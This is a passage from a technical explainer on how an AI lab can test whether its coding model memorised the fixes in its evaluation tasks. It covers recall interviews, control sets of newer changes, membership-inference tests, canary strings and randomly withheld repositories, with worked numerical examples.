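| The name `documents_seen` | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| The 37-second wait | 40% | 0.1% | 98% |

The lab should search the prompt and the repository snapshot for each matching detail before treating it as evidence that the model recalls the fix. If another module already waits 37 seconds, the model may have followed that example. The name `documents_seen` is also weaker evidence if an earlier model wrote the fix, because both models may tend to choose the same names.

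A detail that is weak evidence of memorization in a patch can be strong evidence in an interview. In the Gemini example, the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two patterns that check usernames. A model could easily find that fix after reading the bug report and the code. Gemini produced it from an ID number, which is much harder to explain without memorization.

Automated similarity scores can miss this distinction. Shen and colleagues compared patches using DiffBLEU, which combines the similarity of the edits with that of the surrounding code's structure. It ignores comments and replaces literal values with placeholders, so it would discard both the joke and the 37. This helps it find patches that differ only in superficial details, but those details are often the best evidence that a model is recalling a patch.

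Shen and colleagues counted any patch with a similarity score above 0.75 as memorised. On a set of 300 public security flaws, about 25% of patches from agents with repository access exceeded that threshold, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code. They suggest that the extra context helps models remember more. It could also help models work out the same fix as the original developer, and we can't tell from the similarity scores which explanation is right.

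Even clear copying may not affect the score much. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing whole software projects from a description, with no network access or existing code. The researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each agent's code also appeared in the original project. The highest share for Claude Fable 5 was 98%. Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight of the 13 models never did. Those three models' success rates on the high-overlap tasks differed from their rates on the rest by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 points. With so few high-overlap tasks, the comparison could have missed a much larger effect, but copying clearly didn't guarantee a pass.

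### Questioning a model about internal tasks

A lab could question its model about internal tasks the way OpenAI did. Without showing the model any files, the questioner might ask what the data loader saves in a checkpoint and how it handles older checkpoints. If the model answers `documents_seen` and describes adding up the batch sizes in the schedule, the lab should check whether the questioner mentioned either detail first. The lab should also keep these conversations out of future training data, because the questioner knows the reference change and a careless audit could expose the next model to every answer in the test.

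Debugging tasks may have no patch to compare, because the answer is an explanation. Anthropic's check on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, offers a starting point. Without tools or extended thinking, Mythos Preview got 24.0% right, compared with 86.9% with them. Some correct answers came from long chains of deduction instead of memory. When Anthropic looked only at short responses, 15.1% of the answers were correct.

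In a similar test, the lab could describe the odd training curve to the model and ask for its cause, without providing the repository. But an experienced engineer might guess that the loader had mishandled the change in batch size. A correct answer would be better evidence of recall if it included an arbitrary detail, such as the step at which the original run crashed.

### When the model knows more than it shows

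A model may have learned something useful from a fix without being able to recite it. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested whether models could complete mathematics problems after seeing only the beginning. Another team had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of the words in each problem, could reproduce the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems in one benchmark. A model that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another model's output managed only 2.6%. The further training may have removed the model's ability to recite the problems without removing all the benefit of having seen them, though Anand notes that this isn't proven.

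Partial knowledge can be enough, as in the `edit_only` case. A model could learn the parameter's name from release notes and write the rest of the code itself, so its patch might resemble the reference change only in that name.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* also tested for this kind of reliance on memory by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing its behavior. Models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, but scores on tasks created after the models' release did not fall. Part of the drop may come from losing familiar names, which models would still have when working on future bugs in the same projects. The result therefore shows that models relied on their memory of the projects, but it doesn't show how much they remembered of the fixes.

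A model may also refuse to recite text it remembers. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that models trained as chatbots don't tend to produce training text in response to standard extraction prompts. Researchers have got around this by fine-tuning the model on new data. A lab could do that with a private copy of its model, or prompt the version from before post-training. It should record refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the fix.

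Short answers are a problem too. Cooper says the usual minimum for claiming that a model has reproduced training text is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, since shorter matches can easily happen by chance. The Django check and the two main lines of the data-loader fix are both far shorter. For fixes this small, the lab has to rely on arbitrary details or measure how often matches happen by chance.

### Running the same checks on newer changes

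The lab can measure false positives by running the same checks on changes that its engineers merged after the model's last data cutoff. The model can't have seen those changes in training, so any apparent recall must have another cause, such as a questioner who leaked the answer or a house style that allows few ways to write the change. OpenAI describes no such control in its account of its SWE-bench Verified audit, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for its auditor.

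*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used this control, testing Llama models on books published after the models were trained. For one of them, a 2025 novel, the researchers could extract only the copyright notice, which is much the same in every book. Standard file headers would cause the same kind of false alarm in a codebase.

Anand's results show why the control has to use exactly the same procedure. The study tested models on contest problems from 2026, which were newer than every model in it. The models completed none of the problems word for word after seeing the first 60%, but completed 6.2% of them after seeing the first 80%. Many of the problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", so there was little left to guess. A lab that shows its model all but the last line of a function should expect similar false alarms.

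Suppose the auditor flags 12 of 40 older patches (30%) and 2 of 20 newer ones (10%). This suggests that some of the older patches came from memory, but the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. If the lab had held back six months of training data and had 130 newer tasks, with 13 flagged, the margin would fall to about 15 points.

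The newer changes can also help the lab decide which individual patches look suspicious. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare each candidate's score with the scores of *N* controls that the model could not have seen. They calculate:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If an older patch gets 0.8 from the auditor and one of 20 newer patches scores 0.8 or higher, *p* is 2/21, or about 10%, so a patch the model hadn't seen would score that high about one time in ten. Even if none of the newer patches scored as high, *p* would be 1/21, or about 5%. At that level, a lab that checked 40 older patches should expect about two false alarms. To reduce the rate to 1%, it would need at least 99 newer patches.

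Cooper and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2 32B, given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, correctly produced the next ten tokens 7.5% of the time. The rate was 1.8% for newer passages that it hadn't seen. About a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore text the model could predict without having seen it.

The newer changes have to resemble the older ones in length, difficulty and style. If engineers wrote most of the older fixes and AI models wrote most of the newer ones, a new model may match the newer fixes more often because it writes like its predecessors. The control would then overstate the false-positive rate for the older fixes, and the lab could miss real exposure. A newer change may also contain older code. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem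 with its own control, since a new book can quote an old one. As with a time split, the lab should date each change by when its solution first appeared, not by when engineers merged it.

To find out how often a check misses real exposure, the lab can run it on changes that it knows were in the training data but were never used as test items. If the questioner gets the model to recall only three of 100 such changes, then the model's failure to recall the data-loader fix is almost no evidence that the fix was absent from the training data. Outsiders usually can't run this test because they don't know what the model trained on.

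## Statistical tests for whether a change was in training

Questioning a model may reveal nothing even if the data-loader fix was in its training data. A membership test is a statistical test that looks for subtler evidence that a particular text was in the training data. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text instead of anything the model writes.

### Scoring one line of code

Training adjusts a model to give more probability to each token in its training data, given the tokens before it. A model that trained on a file should therefore predict that file slightly better than it otherwise would. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood. For a text of *n* tokens, it is:

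L = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an L close to zero means the model predicted the text well. Perplexity, e^(−L), is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 3 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

Suppose a lab scores the line `self.documents_seen += batch_size` with the model it is testing and with a reference model that it knows never trained on the fix. The probabilities are invented:

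| Token | Tested model | Log | Reference model | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `self` | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| `.` | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| `documents_seen` | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| `+=` | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| `batch_size` | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Average (L) | | −1.06 | | −1.66 |

The simplest test uses the tested model's L, which here is −1.06 (a perplexity of about 2.9). This value means little by itself, because any model will predict a common line such as `return None` well, whether or not it trained on the file.

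A calibrated test subtracts the reference model's L from the tested model's L, which gives −1.06 − (−1.66) = 0.60. The whole difference comes from the name `documents_seen`, which the tested model assigns 20 times as much probability as the reference model does.

Min-K% needs no reference model. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens, on the theory that a text the model has never seen will usually contain a few very improbable ones. With K set to 20, the test uses one token out of five here, and the score is −3.22. To decide whether that is high or low, the lab still has to compare it with scores for code it knows the model has not seen.

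### Results close to chance

Researchers often report a test's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried five tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub, where it reached about 0.72.

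Duan and colleagues showed that differences in date could explain some of the better results reported in earlier studies. When they compared Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created after August 2023, the AUC of the calibrated test on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The newer articles contained new names and subjects, which made them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to membership. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached the same conclusion about Min-K%. It also found that the AUC varied between 0.4 and 0.7 across random subsets of the same data.

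A lab could make the same mistake by comparing fixes from before and after its data cutoff, for example if its engineers had adopted a new framework in between.

The tests are also poor at recognising near copies. When Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in a training text, the tests usually classified the result as unseen. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that tests for memorisation are unlikely to detect the effects of near copies, and that searching the training data is the better method.

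An AUC can also make a test look more useful than it is. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting how many training texts a test catches when it wrongly flags very few others, such as one in 1,000. An outsider would find even that error rate hard to establish. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that measuring it would mean retraining the model without the text.

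Later tests detected some training data, but mostly in groups of documents. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models to calibrate their test. It beat guessing on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) concluded that the tests work on language models only when researchers combine evidence from several documents.

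### A controlled experiment with OLMo 2

The best evidence so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with some documents added. They matched candidate documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to add. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order, without the added documents, so it was a nearly ideal reference.

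Among 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, a single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The calibrated test had an AUC of 0.767, while tests without a reference model were close to chance. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the calibrated test detected only 3.8% of those in the training data. At that rate, if a model had trained on the answers to 50 of a lab's 100 tasks, the test would identify about two of them.

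Testing documents in groups gave much clearer results. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers would detect training on the group 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A lab with 41 bugs would have enough pairs if it also had comparable fixes that it knew the model had not seen. But the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the quality of the reference, and it rose to 87 when the reference was the checkpoint from just before this stage of training.

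Repetition also made documents easier to detect. After eight exposures, the test caught 79% of documents at the 1% threshold, though this figure is rough because the group had only about 100 pairs. The data-loader fix could easily appear eight times across later snapshots, commits and session logs.

### BenchChecker's two stages

*BenchChecker* first tests whether the model trained on the repository, then uses the repository's public history to judge whether the fix would have been in the training data. It doesn't use the model's probabilities to detect individual fixes.

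For the first stage, it looks for patterns that recur within the repository and include a word that is rare in other projects. It gives the model the code leading up to that word and records a hit if the model produces the word. Since some hits will be lucky guesses, it then calculates how likely the result would be if the model had not trained on the repository. If guessing succeeds 10% of the time and the model gets six out of 20 right, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is:

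Σ C(20, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(20−i), for i from 6 to 20, ≈ 0.011

*BenchChecker* refines this by giving more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

The second stage, which doesn't use the model, finds the version of the repository from the model's training cutoff and checks whether the fix is still there. If developers have rewritten the code and the comparison is unclear, this stage puts the newer code into the buggy program and runs the tests.

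The method was tested on three open models trained on The Stack v2, a public code collection that can be searched to see which fixes were present. Across six benchmarks, its AUC was about 0.9, and it wrongly flagged at most about 10% of absent fixes. Raw log-likelihood, Min-K% and a calibrated test all had AUCs of around 0.5. Some of these did well at recognising whole repositories but failed on fixes, which can be tiny. One fix only changed a `1` to the word `right`, which hardly affected the scores.

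The high AUC shows that public history predicts well what data collectors downloaded, but not that a model has memorized a fix.

The researchers then applied the method to 159 leaderboard submissions, 123 for SWE-bench Verified and 36 for the Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. Closed models did worse on fixes that the method judged unseen. These are the results for the best submission using each of five models on SWE-bench Verified:

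| Model | All tasks | Tasks judged unseen | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% |

On Multi-SWE-bench, scores for the top ten submissions fell by 10% to 56%, but the numbers of tasks were small. The largest drop was from 20 of 128 tasks to 4 of 58.

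Claude 4's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified drops from 76.8% to 70.1% on tasks judged unseen, and about half of that drop occurs because those tasks are harder. Tasks that would take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of the tasks judged unseen. If Claude 4 had kept its usual pass rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 73.4% on the unseen tasks.

*BenchChecker* emphasises the one-to-four-hour tasks, where all of the top ten submissions dropped by more than 20% from tasks judged seen to tasks judged unseen. Claude 4 passed eight of the 17 seen tasks and six of the 25 unseen ones, a gap of 23 percentage points with a margin of error of about 29. The other submissions add little independent support, because they attempted nearly the same tasks and most used models from the same family.

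The division into seen and unseen fixes is also uncertain. According to the first stage, every closed model had trained on the repositories in both benchmarks, so the division depends entirely on the second stage. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, while nearly all the models have cutoffs in 2024 or later, so the unseen group must consist mostly of fixes that developers later removed or rewrote. A model could still have trained on these in an older snapshot or a commit history, which would make the measured drop too small. But code that needed rewriting may have been unusually difficult, which would make the drop too large.

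For models with no published cutoff, *BenchChecker* assumes that the training data ended three months before release. This is too early for some recent models, whose data ended only three or four weeks before release. On old benchmarks the error hardly matters, because it changes the result only if someone rewrote the fix during the missing weeks. On recent tasks, the method could count about two months of fixes as unseen even though the model had trained on them. A lab can avoid the problem by using the actual cutoff dates for its own models.

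### CoDeC and familiarity with a dataset

CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tests a whole dataset at once. It measures the model's average log-likelihood on one item, then measures it again with another item from the same dataset placed in front. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra example usually helps, because it shows what the items look like. If the model has already learned the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what the model remembers. CoDeC's score is the share of items on which the extra example makes the prediction worse:

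score = items with a lower log-likelihood / all items

If an extra bug report made the model's predictions worse for 33 of a lab's 41 bugs, the score would be 80%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data. It separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods. But the training sets were collections such as scientific papers, while the unseen sets included newer benchmarks and news. These are much easier to tell apart than two groups of fixes from the same repository.

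In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions that the model had not seen. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in training, since closely related data can have the same effect. If a model had been trained on a lab's monorepo, CoDeC would probably give high scores to all of the lab's bugs, including future ones. The scores would then measure the model's familiarity with the codebase instead of its exposure to the fixes.

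### Boilerplate and code from related models

Code is repetitive, so a model can predict much of a file it never trained on. Duan and colleagues found that, in unseen GitHub files, 77% of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data. Licence headers, import lines and configuration files can make an unseen file look like training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar problem in machine learning generally. The tests they studied often flagged unseen examples that resembled something in the training data. A lab can reduce these false alarms by scoring only the changed lines.

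Model-authored code is harder to test. A new model may give high probability to its predecessor's code simply because the two models write similar code. Using the predecessor as the reference model can help. Suppose the predecessor wrote the data-loader fix, and the lab still has a version of it from before the fix existed. If that version and the new model both give `documents_seen` a probability of 0.04, the calibrated score for the line falls from 0.60 to zero. The high score against an unrelated reference came from the two models' shared preference for the name. The lab shouldn't use a later version of the predecessor, because if that version trained on the session log, it would hide real exposure in the new model.

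### Comparing checkpoints

A lab can search its own training data, so it often doesn't need a membership test to find out whether the fix was there. If the search finds the fix, the lab can check whether the model retained anything from it by comparing the same scores for checkpoints from before and after the model trained on it.

Banaei and colleagues did this with 24 checkpoints. The probability the model assigned to a document jumped soon after the model trained on it, then declined. Documents added near the start of this stage produced a jump about four times as large as those added near the end, because each adjustment to the model got smaller as training went on. The early documents kept 21% of their gain and the late ones kept 82%, so both groups finished with about the same advantage. In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, models remembered text from late in training better, so a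 lab can't assume that either pattern will hold for its own training schedule.

Most of the effect also survived post-training. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official recipe, 89% of the average difference remained.

A lab would still need a control group when comparing checkpoints. In the same experiment, scientific papers that the model had *not* trained on also became more predictable, because it had trained on similar papers. Their log-likelihood rose by about 0.042 per token, almost twice the extra gain of 0.023 from training on a particular paper. If a lab adds a year of internal code to its training data, every fix in the lab's style will probably become more predictable, so it should check whether the test's fixes gained more than comparable fixes left out of training.

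### Random markers

A lab can get a much more reliable answer if it prepares before training. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a marker, a meaningless string chosen at random from a known set. For the data-loader file, the lab could do this:

1. Generate 1,024 strings of the same form, such as `ref-7Q2M9XKD`.
2. Pick one at random and put it in a comment in the file.
3. After training, put each of the 1,024 strings in the same place in turn and record the log-likelihood that the model gives it.
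4. Rank the strings and see where the chosen one comes.

If the model never trained on the file or anything copied from it, the lab's random choice can't have affected the model. Some strings may be easier to predict than others, but the chosen string is no more likely to be one of those than any other. It will therefore rank first by chance only once in 1,024 times, or about 0.1%. More generally, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* strings is at most:

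k / N

A top-ten rank would occur by chance about 1% of the time. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) gives the same result on a logarithmic scale, where a marker that ranks first among *n* strings has an exposure of log₂(*n*), or 10 for 1,024 strings.

The calculation holds only if the choice of string doesn't influence other training material. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the alternatives, because so many other texts mention it. A lab couldn't use a randomly chosen variable name as its marker either, because engineers would also write it in dashboards, tests and tickets. A string in a comment is safer, though it could still reach the training data through a session log if a coding agent read the file. The marker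 would then show that the model had trained on the file or on something that quoted it.

If the chosen string doesn't rank first, the model may still have trained on the file, since one exposure to a random string may leave very little trace. The lab can make the test more sensitive by putting a different marker in each of several files. Suppose it marks 20 files and 17 of the markers rank in the top half of their sets. This is strong evidence of training even if none ranks first, because a result at least that good would happen by chance only about once in 780 times.

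Repositories that a lab didn't mark in advance may already contain strings that can serve as markers. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use random-looking strings found in the data, such as the hashes that programmers use to identify files. For each string, they generate 127 alternatives of the same form, then test whether the model favours the originals. With 100 strings per dataset, the method identified every training set they tried from two public collections and raised no false alarms on the three held-out sets.

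A lab would have to choose these strings carefully. The hash of a popular software package appears in many public projects, so a model could have learned it without training on the lab's code. The alternatives also have to match the originals exactly in form, because even a difference in capitalization can produce false alarms.

A successful marker test shows that the model trained on the file, but not that seeing the solution improved its score. The model may have memorised a comment at the top of the data loader without learning the counting code 200 lines below it. Or it may have learned the fix but been able to solve the task without it. The lab has to compare pass rates to find out how much exposure adds to the score.

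### Randomly withheld repositories

The most direct way to measure that effect is to leave out some repositories at random. The lab could match its repositories in pairs by size and difficulty, then flip a coin to decide which of each pair to use in training. It would also have to exclude anything derived from the withheld ones, such as session logs and tickets. After training, it would test the model on past tasks from both groups, and on new tasks that engineers solved after the last data cutoff:

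| Repositories | Past tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 55% | 40% |
| Withheld | 30% | 30% |

In this invented example, the model scores 25 points higher on past tasks from the repositories it trained on than on past tasks from the others. Some of that advantage comes from familiarity with the codebase, which also raises its scores on new tasks by 10 points. The remaining 15 points are the estimated effect of exposure to the answers. The lab doesn't have to know which fixes the model memorised, and because it chose the training repositories at random, neither group should be harder on average.

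The main difficulty is having enough repositories. Tasks from the same repository tend to resemble one another, so 200 tasks from 20 repositories provide less information than 200 unrelated tasks. If pass rates typically vary by 15 points between repositories, ten in each group would give a margin of error of about 13 points on the difference between the groups:

1.96 × √(15²/10 + 15²/10) ≈ 13

That is enough to detect the 25-point gap on past tasks, but probably not enough to separate exposure from familiarity. Matching the repositories should reduce the margin somewhat. A lab with a monorepo could randomise folders instead.

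The comparison can also miss part of the effect, because training on some fixes may raise scores in the withheld group too, as with the murder mysteries that Spiesberger and colleagues used.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose adding test items instead of withholding them. The developer deliberately trains on a random selection of items and uses them to learn what exposure looks like in that model. For each remaining item, the developer estimates the probability *m* that the model trained on it and the probability *r* that the model would have solved it without help. With *y* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the corrected result is:

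m × r + (1 − m) × y

If the model passes a task with *m* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.4, the task counts as 0.52 of a pass (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1).

Wei and colleagues tested this on pairs of Hubble models. One model in each pair had trained on test questions and the other had not, so they knew what the corrected score should be. Dropping the exposed questions worked when exposure was random, but not when the model had mostly seen the hard ones, because the remaining questions were too easy. The formula worked better in that case.

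Ten deliberately added items were enough to calibrate *m*, but estimating *r* took far more data. The estimate of *m* was barely better than chance for questions the model had seen only once. The correction would therefore be of little use for a fix that appeared once in the training data, though any effect of such a fix on the score is likely to be small.

Withholding half of the repositories would make the model less useful to the lab's engineers. The lab could run the experiment on a smaller model first, but larger models generally memorise more, so the result would probably underestimate the effect of exposure on the model the lab wants to evaluate.
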